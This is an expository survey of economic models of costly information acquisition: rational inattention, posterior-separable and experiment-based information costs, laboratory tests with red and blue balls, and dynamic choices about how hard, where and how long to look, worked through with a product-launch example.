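In most models of learning, a decider gets the reward as soon as they choose. But an animal that chooses a food source must still walk to it, and where it walks while undecided affects both what it can see and how far it will have to go. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva, 2026) models this with a line that has a known reward at one end and an uncertain reward at the other. The decider starts between them and gets noisy observations of the uncertain reward at fixed times. Moving and waiting both reduce the decider's payoff, especially moving fast.

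They find that it is often best to delay reaching either reward when the two are hard to tell apart and waiting has little downside. In one example, the known reward is 1. The decider estimates the other reward at 1.10 after both the first and second observations and still does not commit, although there is enough time to reach the reward before the third. If the estimate after the second observation is instead 1.90, the decider goes straight to the uncertain reward.

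Under some conditions, there is a limit to the number of observations that can be useful. If each has a noise standard deviation of σ, then after j observations the next one can raise the expected reward by at most

σ / √(2πj(j + 1))

This is the gain to someone who is exactly undecided between the two rewards, and it shrinks as j grows. Let D be the cost of waiting for the next observation and C the highest possible cost of going to the better-looking reward now. Once the gain is no more than D − C, waiting cannot help, even if moving to the reward afterwards had no cost. With σ = 0.5, D = 0.05 and C = 0.025, the gain falls below D − C = 0.025 at j = 8, so the decider can ignore every observation after the eighth. The result requires D > C, so waiting for one more observation must cost more than reaching a reward.

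The decider's position matters more if the uncertain reward is easier to judge from nearby. Wang and colleagues compare noise that has a standard deviation of 0.25 everywhere with noise whose standard deviation falls from 0.4 at the known reward to 0.1 at the uncertain one. In both cases the first observation slightly favours the known reward. While waiting for the second observation, the decider moves slowly towards the known reward if the noise is constant, but towards the uncertain reward if the noise depends on position. It does this to see the uncertain reward better, even though that reward currently looks worse.

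In the example, the second observation shows that the uncertain reward is slightly better than the known one, with an estimate of about 1.01 in both cases. But the decider with constant noise has already moved so far towards the known reward that this advantage is too small to justify turning back.

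## 2003 to 2023: the cost of attention and the choice of what to learn

So far, the company has chosen from a list of sources, such as the three launch tests. In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims proposed a theory, *rational inattention*, in which a decision-maker can instead design any signal, subject to a limit on how much uncertainty it removes or, in later versions, a penalty for removing it. The limit or penalty represents the effort of taking in facts, even when they are freely available, as in a newspaper or a timetable.

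Sims measured uncertainty by entropy (H). He treated the expected fall in entropy from an experiment as its cost, whereas Lindley had treated it as the benefit. Economists who use it as a cost call it *mutual information*.

A signal costs λ times its mutual information, where λ is the payoff the decision maker gives up per unit of information. Economists usually use natural logarithms, so the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

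In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay give one reason for using entropy. If someone learns by asking yes-or-no questions that each have the same cost, the cost of a signal is proportional to the expected number of questions needed to produce it. A cost per unit of information also lets people give a decision more attention when more is at stake, which the fixed capacity in Sims's 2003 model does not allow.

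### The choice formula

Matějka and McKay found how such a decider behaves. Write P(i) for the overall probability of choosing action i, and v(i) for its payoff in the actual state. Then

P(i | state) = P(i) × e^(v(i)/λ) / [sum over actions j of P(j) × e^(v(j)/λ)]

The choice is partly random because the signal is noisy. An action that looks good beforehand has a high P(i), and the decider often chooses it even when its actual payoff is low. If nothing distinguishes the actions beforehand, the formula becomes the multinomial logit, a standard model of how people choose among a few options. The overall probabilities are the ones that maximise

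sum over states of P(state) × λ × log [ sum over actions j of P(j) × e^(v(j)/λ) ]

Researchers can therefore calculate choice probabilities without first finding the signal. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) uses this to estimate λ, which is lower when information is clearly organised and easy to interpret.

The decision maker chooses what to learn as well as how much. Matějka and McKay imagine a traveller who can take a train, with a known payoff of 1/2, or either of two buses, each equally likely to be fast (payoff 1) or slow (payoff 0). If the buses always run at the same speed, the traveller treats them as a single option. If one is fast whenever the other is slow, the traveller ignores the train and tries only to find out which bus is fast.

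### The launch decision at 50 per nat

Suppose the company can design its own market research at a cost of 50 per nat. It needs only two signals, one for launching and one for dropping, because distinguishing between signals that lead to the same action would waste money. By the choice formula, the probability of success must be e² = 7.39 times as high after the launch signal as after the drop signal, and the probability of failure must be 7.39 times as high after the drop signal as after the launch signal. The only posterior probabilities of success that satisfy both conditions are 0.881 after the launch signal and 0.119 after the drop signal.

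The two posteriors must average to the prior, so at a prior of 0.7 the company launches with probability (0.7 − 0.119) / (0.881 − 0.119) = 0.76. The next table compares the signal it designs with the balanced test.

| Prior | Chance of launch if the product would succeed | Chance of launch if it would fail | Overall chance of launch | Posteriors with the designed signal | Posteriors with the balanced test |
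|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.881 or 0.119 | 0.632 or 0.097 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.881 or 0.119 | 0.8 or 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.881 or 0.119 | 0.903 or 0.368 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 (learns nothing) | 0.973 or 0.692 |

The balanced test has fixed error rates, so its posteriors change with the prior, whereas a company that designs its own signal adjusts the error rates to keep the posteriors fixed. At a prior of 0.7, the company designs something like the failure-revealing test, which stops 70% of bad products and only 4% of good ones. If the prior is above 0.881, the company launches without learning anything, and if it is below 0.119, it drops the product without learning anything.

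At a prior of 0.7, the designed signal gives an expected payoff of 58.1 and costs 12.3, which leaves 45.8, compared with 40 from launching at once. At the same price per nat, the company would net 44.5 with the failure-revealing test, 41.8 with the balanced one and 31.5 with the success-revealing one. Perfect information would cost 30.5 and leave 39.5. However low the price per nat, the company never buys complete certainty, because the entropy curve is infinitely steep at 0 and 1, so removing the last trace of doubt always costs more than it is worth.

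### Posterior-separable costs and the graphical solution

Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, introduced a wider class of costs that keeps much of this structure. Let G be any convex function of belief, which one can read as a measure of certainty. A *posterior-separable cost* is the expected increase in G:

cost = sum over signals of P(s) × G(posterior after s) − G(prior)

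The entropy cost is the case G = −λH. The cost is *uniformly* posterior-separable if G is the same function at every prior, as it is for entropy. DeGroot's measures of information have the same form, with G equal to the negative of his uncertainty function.

With such a cost, one can find the best signal on a graph. Let N(p) = V(p) − G(p), the best payoff at belief p minus the certainty at that belief. The expected payoff after costs is the average of N over the posteriors, plus G(prior). Since G(prior) does not depend on the signal, the decider should choose the posteriors that average to the prior and give the highest average of N.

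In the launch example, the graph of N rises and levels off as belief approaches 0.5, turns sharply upwards there, and levels off again near 1. A string stretched over the top of the graph would touch it at 0.119 and 0.881 and run straight between them. At a prior of 0.7, the string is at 76.3 and the graph at 70.5, so the net gain from learning is 5.8. The string is the same for every prior, so any prior between the two points leads to the same posteriors, 0.119 and 0.881. Outside the two points, the string lies on the graph and learning gains nothing.

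Economists call this method *concavification*, a technique borrowed from the theory of repeated games, because the string traces the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the graph. Mensch and Malik (2024), in *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition*, discuss another cost that suits the method, one proportional to the expected fall in variance. With two states, this cost is a price k times the expected squared change in belief. For the launch decision, the string then touches the graph at 0.5 − 50/k and 0.5 + 50/k. At k = 200, the posteriors are 0.25 and 0.75. At k = 100 or less, the company learns the state exactly, so not every cost in the class rules out certainty as the entropy cost does.

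An outside observer cannot see G but can use choices to test whether one exists. Denti (2022), in *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*, gives conditions that choices must satisfy if the cost is posterior-separable, and finds situations in which the assumption is not compelling.

### Red and blue balls

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested these theories on students in New York. Each screen showed 100 balls, each red or blue, and the best choice depended on how many were red. The students knew the prior probabilities and had no time limit. They could always choose correctly by counting, so their mistakes indicated how much effort they thought the right answer was worth. The published version, Dean and Neligh (2023), has the same main conclusions.

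**Attention responds to the options.** In Dean and Neligh's first experiment, 28 students saw 49 or 51 red balls with equal probability. They could take 50 points for certain or an option that paid a little less with 49 red balls and a little more with 51. Each point added one percentage point to their chance of winning $20. When there were 51 red balls, they chose the second option 28.3% of the time. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. The share choosing the second option when there were 51 rose to 55.6%. If attention were fixed, an extra option could only take choices away from the others. The third option had made it worthwhile to look closely, and some students who did found that the second option was best.

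**Attention responds less to rewards than an entropy cost implies.** In the second experiment, 52 students earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize for a correct answer. Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. This counts against a fixed capacity for attention, under which accuracy would not rise with the reward. The choices of 81% of the students were consistent with some cost of information. But with an entropy cost, a person who is right 67% of the time for 5 points should almost never be wrong for 95.

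Students with different attention costs can produce a flat average response even if each of them follows the entropy model, so Dean and Neligh compared reward levels student by student. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly less than the entropy model predicts, and in 8 it rose significantly more. *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* (Caplin and Dean, 2013) had already reported the same weak response and proposed more flexible versions of entropy that fitted it better.

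**Posteriors move little with the prior, but the test is weak.** In Dean and Neligh's third experiment, 54 students could earn $10 for identifying which of two states held, 47 or 53 red balls. The prior probability of the first state was 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 or 0.85. Under any uniformly posterior-separable cost, students should keep the same posteriors until the prior passes the higher posterior, then stop learning and always choose the likelier state. Dean and Neligh inferred each student's posteriors from choices at the 0.5 prior and used them to predict who should stop. At priors of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.85, 35%, 27% and 29% of the students who should have stopped always chose the likelier state, compared with 0%, 7% and 13% of those who should have continued. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most students who should have stopped did not. Among those who should clearly have continued,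 only one of six comparisons of posteriors showed a significant change, though two of the three groups had 10 students or fewer.

### States that are hard to tell apart

The fourth experiment tested a more basic feature of entropy. The number of red balls could take between 8 and 20 equally likely values around 50, and 23 students could earn $10 for correctly saying which side of the middle it was on. Entropy depends only on probabilities, so if it determines the cost of attention, students should be as accurate with 51 red balls as with 60, because the correct answer and the reward are the same. But each additional ball away from 50 raised the chance of a correct answer by about 3 percentage points.

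Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in an earlier draft of their paper, call this property *invariance under compression* and identify it as the key axiom of the entropy model. Under this axiom, merging states with the same payoffs changes nothing. That is reasonable if the states are labels on a list, but not if they are quantities that someone has to measure.

One reply is that the theory concerns reading a figure, not measuring it. *The Cost of Information* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) gives the example of US GDP per head. A newspaper reader can read the last digit as easily as the first, but the statisticians who produce the figure find it far harder to learn whether it is even than whether it is above 50,000. But distance still mattered for the students with the balls, who were only looking at a screen.

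The alternative is to make the cost of information depend on how similar the states are. Hébert and Woodford assign states to overlapping neighbourhoods, and the cost of telling two states apart depends on how many neighbourhoods they share. The model that best fitted Dean and Neligh's data combined such neighbourhoods with a more flexible response to rewards. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025), in *Modeling information acquisition*, sort states into groups. The decision maker first learns which group contains the true state and then learns about the states within it. They also propose costs outside the posterior-separable class, which measure how far the signal probabilities in each state lie from a common reference distribution. With these costs, accuracy can respond more weakly to rewards than it does under entropy costs.

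### A price that depends on the buyer's beliefs

If information costs 50 per nat, one run of the balanced test costs 9.6 when the prior probability of success is 0.5, 3.6 when it is 0.9 and 0.4 when it is 0.99. A company certain of success could run the test for free. This is odd if the cost is a market research firm's bill, since the firm does the same work whatever its client believes. As Liang points out, a market price or physical cost of producing information should be the same for everyone.

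Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini (2022), in *Experimental Cost of Information*, show that in many cases a cost that depends on posteriors in this way cannot be derived from a cost on the experiment itself. They argue that this conflict causes the known difficulties of using rational inattention in games, where a player's prior depends on what the other players do. With such a cost, a player who is sure of an opponent's move can check it at no cost, so a small change in how the opponent plays changes the cost of every inspection.

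A defender can answer that the effort of absorbing information does depend on what a person already believes, because someone who is nearly sure has fewer questions to ask. Bloedel and colleagues add that this dependence affects only predictions that compare problems with different priors.

### Paying for likelihood ratios

Pomatto and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2023, start instead from the price of the experiment. They require that:

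- experiments with the same informational content cost the same;
- two independent experiments together cost the sum of their prices;
- an experiment that works with probability 1/2, and otherwise yields nothing, costs half as much as one that always works;
- small changes to an experiment change its cost only slightly.

They prove that only one family of costs meets these requirements:

cost = sum over ordered pairs of states (i, j) of β(i, j) × [ sum over signals of P(s | i) × log( P(s | i) / P(s | j) ) ]

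The term in square brackets is the divergence that Chernoff used to choose experiments. It is the average strength of the evidence against state j when state i is true, and β(i, j) is the cost of one unit of that evidence. The formula does not include the prior.

For the balanced test, the divergence is 0.83 in each state, so if a test costs 3, the two βs must add up to 3.61. Ten tests then cost 30, and a hundred cost 300. By contrast, with an entropy cost of 50 per nat and a prior of 0.5, the first test costs 9.6 and the second adds 6.3, but an unlimited number, which would reveal the state, costs only 34.7 in total. That is 3.6 times the cost of the first test, which is implausible for anyone who has to produce the evidence.

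Unequal βs allow the cost of proving a claim to differ from the cost of refuting it. Pomatto and colleagues use Karl Popper's example of the claim that all swans are white. One look at the sky may reveal a black swan and refute the claim, but no single look could confirm it. In the launch example, suppose the whole 3.61 is the price of evidence against failure when the product would succeed, and the revealing tests give false results 1% of the time. The balanced test still costs 3, but the success-revealing test costs 7.6 and the failure-revealing test costs 3.1. Under entropy, the two revealing tests would cost the same at even odds. The theory excludes tests that never give a false result, because conclusive evidence would have an infinite price.

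For states that are numbers, Pomatto and colleagues propose β(i, j) = κ/(i − j)², where κ scales the cost, so nearby states cost more to tell apart. They derive this by assuming that the difficulty depends only on the distance between the states, and that a measurement with a given normally distributed error costs the same whatever the possible states. Accuracy on the balls task should then rise smoothly with distance from 50. Under this formula, learning whether GDP per head is even costs about 6,700 times as much as learning, equally reliably, whether it is above 50,000.

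The main weakness is the assumption of constant marginal cost. It suits a telephone survey in which each call takes the same time, but not research with large fixed costs, such as building a laboratory. Pomatto and colleagues think whether the assumption holds is an empirical question for each application.

### Costs that come from sampling

Constant prices per experiment lead back to Wald's problem, in which the company runs one test at a time and stops when it is sure enough. Take the measure of certainty

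G(p) = (2p − 1) × log( p / (1 − p) )

One balanced test raises this measure by 0.83 on average, whatever the company's current belief. If a test costs 3, the expected cost of any sensible stopping rule is therefore 3.61 times the expected increase in G. For example, a company that starts with a belief of 0.5, where G is 0, and stops at a lead of two ends with a belief of 0.941 or 0.059, where G is 2.45. It runs 2.94 tests on average, which cost 8.8 in total, and 3.61 × 2.45 gives the same figure. A company that pays for each test therefore behaves as if it paid a uniformly posterior-separable cost.

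Stephen Morris and Philipp Strack proved a general version for a decider who watches a signal with normally distributed noise and pays for the time spent watching. With two states, the decider can reach any pair of posteriors, one on each side of the prior, by choosing when to stop. With more states, the decider can reach only some sets of posteriors. In the launch example, the string touches at 0.044 and 0.956, and the company nets 35.5 at even odds. It nets 35.3 when it runs whole balanced tests and stops at a lead of two, so being able to stop at exactly the right belief adds only 0.2.

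Sampling can also produce an entropy cost, but only if each observation costs less as the decider becomes surer, in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the decider gives to one of two states. This assumption is hard to defend for a laboratory and easier to defend for a reader who skims what they already expect.

In *The Indirect Cost of Information*, Zhong (2020) lets the decider combine any available experiments in any order. The *direct cost* is the price of each experiment, and the *indirect cost* of a result is the lowest expected cost of reaching it. Suppose an agency sells a single report that is right 16 times out of 17, as accurate as the company's own tests when it stops at a lead of two. If the agency charges 12, the company should run its own tests, and the indirect cost of that accuracy is 8.8. If the agency charges 6, the company should buy the report.

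Zhong proves that a cost can be an indirect cost if and only if more informative results never cost less and buying a result in one step never costs more than buying it in two. For a uniformly posterior-separable cost, one step and two steps cost the same. Barilla (2025) notes in *When and what to learn in a changing world* that such a cost gives no reason to spread learning over time. Zhong finds that if the decider is impatient and the cost of each day's learning rises more than proportionally with the amount learned, it is best to wait for rare, decisive news.

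The indirect cost is uniformly posterior-separable only if gathering evidence in many tiny steps never costs more than buying it all at once. The agency's report at 6 would break this condition. When the condition holds, it removes much of the conflict over prior beliefs. Each balanced test can have the same price for every client, as it would at a market research firm, while the expected cost of reaching a given degree of certainty still depends on the client's prior beliefs.

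## 2001 to 2022: choosing between sources while deciding when to stop

Wald's company decides when to stop, but it has only one test to use. Rational inattention lets the company design any signal it likes, and it then learns everything in one step. As time passes, a real company decides how hard to look, what to look at and for how long, and each choice affects the others. Since 2001 economists have built models that combine these choices. Most run in continuous time, with evidence arriving at every instant, because calculus can then replace much of the backward induction.

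### How hard to look

Moscarini and Smith (2001), in *The Optimal Level of Experimentation*, kept Wald's single source but let the decider choose the intensity of research, n, roughly the number of draws per month. Research costs c(n) per month, which rises more than proportionally with n because extra researchers are less able and laboratories working at the same time duplicate each other's results. The decider also discounts later payoffs at an interest rate r, and so weighs getting the evidence sooner against the higher cost of faster research.

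One might expect the company to do the most research at a belief of 0.5, where information is worth the most. But the best intensity depends on v, the expected payoff from the best plan of research and action. The benefit of research at any moment is proportional to n. At the best n, an extra unit is worth exactly what it costs, c′(n), so the total benefit is n × c′(n). Waiting costs the company r × v per month, and in the best plan the benefit of research, after its cost, just makes up for that:

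n × c′(n) − c(n) = r × v

The left side rises with n, so the company should do more research when its position is worth more. If c(n) = n², for example, then n = √(rv). At an interest rate of 1% a month, the company should choose an intensity of 0.5 when its position is worth 25 and 0.9 when it is worth 81. In the launch decision, v rises with the probability of success, so the company speeds up research after good news and slows it down after bad news. An impatient company prefers to put off expensive research until it is close to a launch.

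Moscarini and Smith point out that clinical trials of new drugs in the US also grow from phase to phase. This is weak evidence for the theory, since the regulator prescribes the phases.

Wald's rule of one observation at a time is a limiting case. As the interest rate falls to zero, the company has no reason to hurry, and the best intensity also falls to zero unless keeping the laboratory open has its own cost. If instead c(n) becomes almost proportional to n, the company loses its reason to spread research out and buys a huge sample at the start.

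### Why slow decisions are often worse

In many laboratory experiments, people who take longer to choose between two items are less likely to pick the one they had rated higher. This is puzzling, because they have had more time to gather evidence. Wald's rule does not explain it, because a company that runs balanced tests until one result leads by two is right 16 times out of 17, whether it stops after two tests or after ten.

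Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, explain the pattern by changing what the decider is unsure about. The company in the launch example knows that a wrong choice costs 100, so a long run of mixed results is just bad luck. But someone choosing between two snacks does not know how much better the better one is. Mixed results suggest that the two are almost equally good, in which case a mistake matters little and further thought is not worth the time.

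In their model, the person pays a constant cost per unit of time to receive noisy signals of how much they would enjoy each item. Both the noise and the person's prior are normally distributed. If Z is the total lead of one item over the other after time t, the person's best estimate of the difference between them is

Z / (t + k)

where k is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior. If k = 1, a lead of 2 after one minute suggests a difference of 1, but the same lead after nine minutes suggests a difference of only 0.2. The lead at which it is best to stop therefore shrinks towards zero, eventually in proportion to 1/t.

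Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, for a given pair of items, later choices are less accurate exactly when the lead needed to stop falls over time. The best stopping rule need not lower the required lead at every moment, so accuracy for a particular pair can sometimes rise. But averaged over pairs drawn from the person's prior, slower decisions are always less accurate. People who get clear signals stop early and are usually right, and easy choices end sooner than hard ones. These two effects outweigh the benefit of having more evidence.

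The person could also divide their attention unequally between the items, but an equal split throughout is best if they are equally unsure about both. The choice of source is more interesting when the sources can prove different things.

### Two sources that can each prove one state

Che and Mierendorff (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, study a decider with two states, two actions and two sources. The sources are continuous versions of the two revealing tests in the launch example. The company has one unit of attention and gives a share α to the success-revealing source and the rest to the failure-revealing source. If the product would succeed, a report arrives at a rate of αλ, so the probability that it arrives in a short time dt is αλ dt. If the product would fail, an alarm arrives at a rate of (1 − α)λ. Either one settles the question. Learning costs c per month, and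 the company may also discount later payoffs.

Until there is a report or an alarm, the company learns from their absence. Over a short time dt, the probability of hearing nothing is 1 − αλ dt if the product would succeed and 1 − (1 − α)λ dt if it would fail. By Bayes' rule, hearing nothing multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of these, which is approximately 1 − (2α − 1)λ dt. The logarithm of the odds therefore falls at a rate of (2α − 1)λ. Since a small change dp in belief changes the logarithm of the odds by dp / (p(1 − p)),

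dp/dt = −λ(2α − 1) × p(1 − p)

Until proof arrives, the company's belief in success falls if it watches only the success-revealing source (α = 1), rises if it watches only the failure-revealing source (α = 0), and stays the same if it divides its attention equally.

Che and Mierendorff call a source *biased* towards the state that becomes more likely when the source produces no proof. The failure-revealing source is therefore biased towards success. They prove that the best plan is always one of three, and that the decider never switches from one to another:

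- *Immediate action*: the company launches or drops the product without learning anything.
- *Own-biased learning*: the company uses the source biased towards the state it thinks more likely. If it leans towards launching, it looks for proof of failure. Hearing nothing makes it more confident, and it launches once it is confident enough.
- *Opposite-biased learning*: the company uses the source biased towards the state it thinks less likely. If it leans towards launching, it looks for proof of success. Hearing nothing makes it less confident, until it reaches a belief at which it divides its attention equally and waits for proof, however long that takes.

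### Which plan to follow at which belief

Suppose λ is 1 per month, learning costs 10 per month and the company does not discount. A company that leans towards launching looks for proof of failure. Over a short time dt, it pays 10 dt and has a probability of (1 − p) dt of discovering a failure, which saves 100. Looking is worthwhile until p reaches 0.9, when the company launches. By symmetry, a company that leans towards dropping the product drops it when p falls to 0.1.

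The next table compares the plans at four priors. The payoffs are after the cost of learning.

| Prior | Payoff from acting at once | Own-biased: average months | Own-biased: chance of a mistake | Own-biased: payoff | Opposite-biased: average months | Opposite-biased: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.54 | 5.6% | 29.0 | 2.00 | 30.0 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 1.17 | 7.8% | 50.6 | 1.85 | 51.5 |
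| 0.85 | 70 | 0.45 | 9.4% | 71.1 | 1.56 | 69.4 |
| 0.95 | 90 | – | – | – | 1.25 | 82.5 |

Opposite-biased learning never leads to a mistake, because the company waits for proof, but it can be slow. At a prior of 0.85, a company that looks for proof of success will probably find it within a month or two. If the product would fail, though, the company's belief takes 1.7 months without news to fall to 0.5, and finding proof of failure then takes another two months on average.

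Own-biased learning has a time limit. At the same prior of 0.85, the odds of success are 5.67 to 1. After ln(9/5.67) = 0.46 months without an alarm, they reach 9 to 1 and the company launches. In that time it discovers only 37% of bad products, so its chance of launching a bad one is 0.15 × 0.63 = 9.4%. The quick plan is better when the company is already nearly sure, because it can reach a probability of 0.9 quickly and has few mistakes left to prevent. When it is less sure, reaching 0.9 takes longer and accuracy matters more.

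With these numbers, opposite-biased learning is best at beliefs between 0.215 and 0.785, and own-biased learning is best between 0.1 and 0.215 and between 0.785 and 0.9. If learning costs only 5 per month, the range for opposite-biased learning widens to between 0.07 and 0.93, and own-biased learning is best only between 0.05 and 0.07 and between 0.93 and 0.95.

The cost of learning also determines which plans are ever used. If there is no discounting and a wrong choice costs K in either state, then:

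- at a cost of Kλ/2 or more per month, it is never worth learning anything;
- at a cost between Kλ/(1 + e²) and Kλ/2, own-biased learning is the only kind of learning worth doing;
- at a lower cost, own-biased learning is best at fairly extreme beliefs and opposite-biased learning at moderate ones.

In the launch example these limits are 50 and 11.9 per month. If both kinds of mistake cost twice as much, the limits double.

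Two companies with slightly different priors can therefore behave very differently. Suppose one starts at 0.7 and the other at 0.85. The first looks for proof of success. If it finds none, its belief falls to 0.59 after half a month and to 0.5 after 0.85 months, when it starts to watch both sources. The second looks for proof of failure and, if it finds none, launches after 0.46 months.

This pattern depends on the decider being able to keep learning. With a single draw at a prior of 0.7, the failure-revealing test was worth 18 and the success-revealing one only 2. In an example from Che and Mierendorff, payoffs are 1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one, a period of learning costs 0.125, and a source reveals its state with probability 0.85 per period. If there is only one period to learn, own-biased learning is always better. If there are two, opposite-biased learning is better in the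 first period at beliefs between 0.27 and 0.73. When an opposite-biased source reveals nothing, the decider is left unsure, which is a poor result if they must act now but less of a problem if they can look again.

They also show why the decider does not need a more balanced source. Suppose the decider can choose any test with two results, as long as the probabilities of a correct result in the two states add up to no more than a fixed total. Then at every belief one of the two extreme tests is at least as good as any other. All three launch tests have the same total (0.8 + 0.8 = 1 + 0.6 = 1.6), which is why the company's best rule in the earlier sequential problem never used the balanced test.

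The main pattern still holds when a small share of reports are false, and early reports of success are then more reliable than late ones. Suppose such reports arrive 20 times as often for good products as for bad ones. If the company believes there is a 70% chance that its product is good when a report arrives, the chance that the product is bad falls to 2.1%. If the company has heard nothing for so long that its belief has dropped to 50%, the same report leaves a 4.8% chance. This is another reason why slow decisions can be less accurate than fast ones.

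The pattern changes more if one state is much easier to prove than the other, and the company may never look for proof of the harder one. If attention to a single source has diminishing returns, the company should divide its attention at most beliefs, but still favor the same sources as before.

### Echo chambers and their reverse

Che and Mierendorff apply their model to voters who choose between a left-wing and a right-wing candidate and can read a left-wing or a right-wing newspaper. In the model, the right-wing newspaper is biased towards the right because it prints news that favours the left only if the evidence is conclusive. Such news is rare but counts as proof, while the newspaper's ordinary coverage favours the right and only weakly persuades readers who know about the bias.

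If reading is costly enough to rule out opposite-biased learning, every voter who reads anything reads the paper on their own side. They become surer of their views as long as they find no proof to the contrary. This is an *echo chamber*, even though the voters are rational and are looking for the strongest evidence against their own side. Che and Mierendorff measure polarisation by the gap between the median beliefs on the right and the left, which grows over time.

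When reading takes less effort, voters with fairly extreme views still behave this way, but moderates do the reverse. A moderate right-wing voter reads the left-wing paper, because it prints good news about the right only when the evidence is overwhelming. If it prints none, the voter becomes less sure, and eventually reads both papers until one of them prints conclusive evidence.

Suppose the left-wing candidate is better and the numbers are the same as in the launch example. A voter who starts with a probability of 0.85 that the right-wing candidate is better still votes for that candidate 63% of the time. A voter who starts at 0.7 always learns the truth eventually.

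The model has no deadline, such as an election day. Che and Mierendorff expect that voters would turn to their own side's papers as a deadline approached, for the same reason that own-biased learning is better when only one period is left. They cite a study of the 2004 US election which found that partisan media use intensified towards election day.

### A bias that is best for a single question

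*The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026) again covers the case with only one chance to learn. The decider has two hypotheses, can ask one question with two possible answers, and can choose how much the question leans towards either hypothesis. A neutral question is best when the hypotheses are equally likely, and as one becomes more likely, the best question leans further towards it.

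In one of their examples, a neutral question gives the right answer 69% of the time under either hypothesis. At a prior of 0.7 it is worthless, because a decider who ignores it and picks the likelier hypothesis is right 70% of the time. The best question at this prior gives an answer favouring the likelier hypothesis 96% of the time if that hypothesis is true and 68% of the time if it is false. A favourable answer is weak confirmation, but an unfavourable one is strong enough to change the decider's mind. Asking this question reduces the chance of error from 30% to 23%.

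This is own-biased learning, which Brody and colleagues derive using quantum probability. In that theory, the answers to different questions have no joint distribution, and the order of the questions can affect the posterior. The bias doesn't require quantum probability, since the one-draw comparison of the launch tests gives the same result with ordinary probability.

The quantum setting does matter for their results about repeated questions. If each question is the best one at the current belief, the posterior after any number of questions depends only on the prior, the number of questions and the last answer, so the decider needs to remember very little. Their results also depend on no source trying to deceive the decider, an assumption they accept is often false in public life.

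### When both hypotheses could be true

In the models with two states, proving one hypothesis disproves the other. *Dynamic Choice of Information Sources* (Mayskaya, 2019) allows both hypotheses to be true, or neither. The decider can prove each one but cannot disprove it, and pays a constant cost while looking. In the first phase of the best plan, the decider looks for proof of the hypothesis with the higher index. The index depends on the probabilities and on the payoffs if both hypotheses are true. In the second phase, the decider looks for proof of only one hypothesis.

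When at most one hypothesis can be true, the first phase doesn't depend on the payoffs, and the decider investigates whichever hypothesis is more likely. Suppose an air crash was due to pilot error with probability 0.5, to a mechanical fault with probability 0.3 and to something else with probability 0.2. If proof of a true cause arrives at a rate of 1 per month, the investigators should look only for pilot error for the first ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51 months. If they find nothing, pilot error and mechanical fault are then equally likely, and the investigators should divide their attention equally between them.

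The airline and the manufacturer may disagree about what to do if nobody finds the cause, but if the stakes are high enough, they should agree about where to look. Mayskaya thinks this result would probably not hold if the decision maker discounted the future, because they would then want to settle the more important question first.

### Learning a total from its parts

In another group of models, evidence accumulates gradually and is never conclusive. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2022) considers someone who wants to know a weighted total of several unknown quantities, called attributes. For example, a governor who can test for a disease in different cities might want to know the total number of cases. The prior over the attributes is normal, and each attribute has one source. The decider has one unit of attention at every moment to spend on the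 sources. Spending time T on a source is equivalent to seeing its attribute once with a normally distributed error of variance 1/T.

Suppose the company wants to know the total demand for its product at home and abroad. Its prior variance is 6 for home demand and 1 for foreign demand, and the two are independent. It should first study only the home market. The precision of its estimate of home demand, which is the reciprocal of the variance, starts at 1/6 and rises by 1 per unit of time. After 5/6 of a unit it reaches 1, the same as for foreign demand. From then on, the company should divide its attention equally between the two markets.

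With two attributes, the time to spend on the first source alone is

t = (cov₁ − cov₂) / (α₂ × D)

where cov₁ and cov₂ are the prior covariances of each attribute with the total, and the first is the larger. α₂ is the weight of the second attribute in the total, and D is the product of the two prior variances minus the square of the covariance between the attributes. After that, the decider divides attention in proportion to the weights. Liang and colleagues give these examples, in which the prior variances are always 6 and 1:

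| Covariance between the attributes | Total | Time on the first source alone | Division of attention afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | first + second | 5/6 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 2 | first + second | 5/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 2 | first + 2 × second | 3/2 | 1/3 and 2/3 |

The first stage is longer in the second example than in the first because studying the first attribute also reduces uncertainty about the second, so it takes longer for uncertainty about the two to become equal.

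The same order is best regardless of the decision, the cost of waiting or when the decider stops. Because all the distributions are normal, the plan for dividing attention matters only through the remaining variance of the total at each moment. A plan that minimizes this variance at every moment is at least as good as any other plan in every decision problem. The decider can therefore choose the order first and then work out when to stop. The prior means do not affect the order. A company that is almost sure that demand is high should study the two markets in the same order as one that is undecided, but it will stop sooner.

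Such a plan must exist, however. Someone with more total time must never want to have spent less of it on one of the sources, because they cannot take back attention they have already given. Liang and colleagues compare this with consumers who buy more of every good as their income rises. With two attributes, the condition is

cov₁ + cov₂ ≥ 0

The condition always holds if the weights are equal or the attributes are not negatively correlated. Suppose instead that the prior variances are 10 and 1, the covariance is −3, and the total is the first attribute plus four times the second. The covariances with the total are −2 and 1, so the condition fails. The prior variance of the total is 2. If the decider has 0.1 units of time, studying only the first attribute is best, and reduces the variance to 1.80, compared with 1.91 for the second. With 1 unit, studying only the second is best, and reduces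 it to 1.50, compared with 1.64 for the first. No single order is best for both lengths of time, so the decider needs to know when they are likely to stop.

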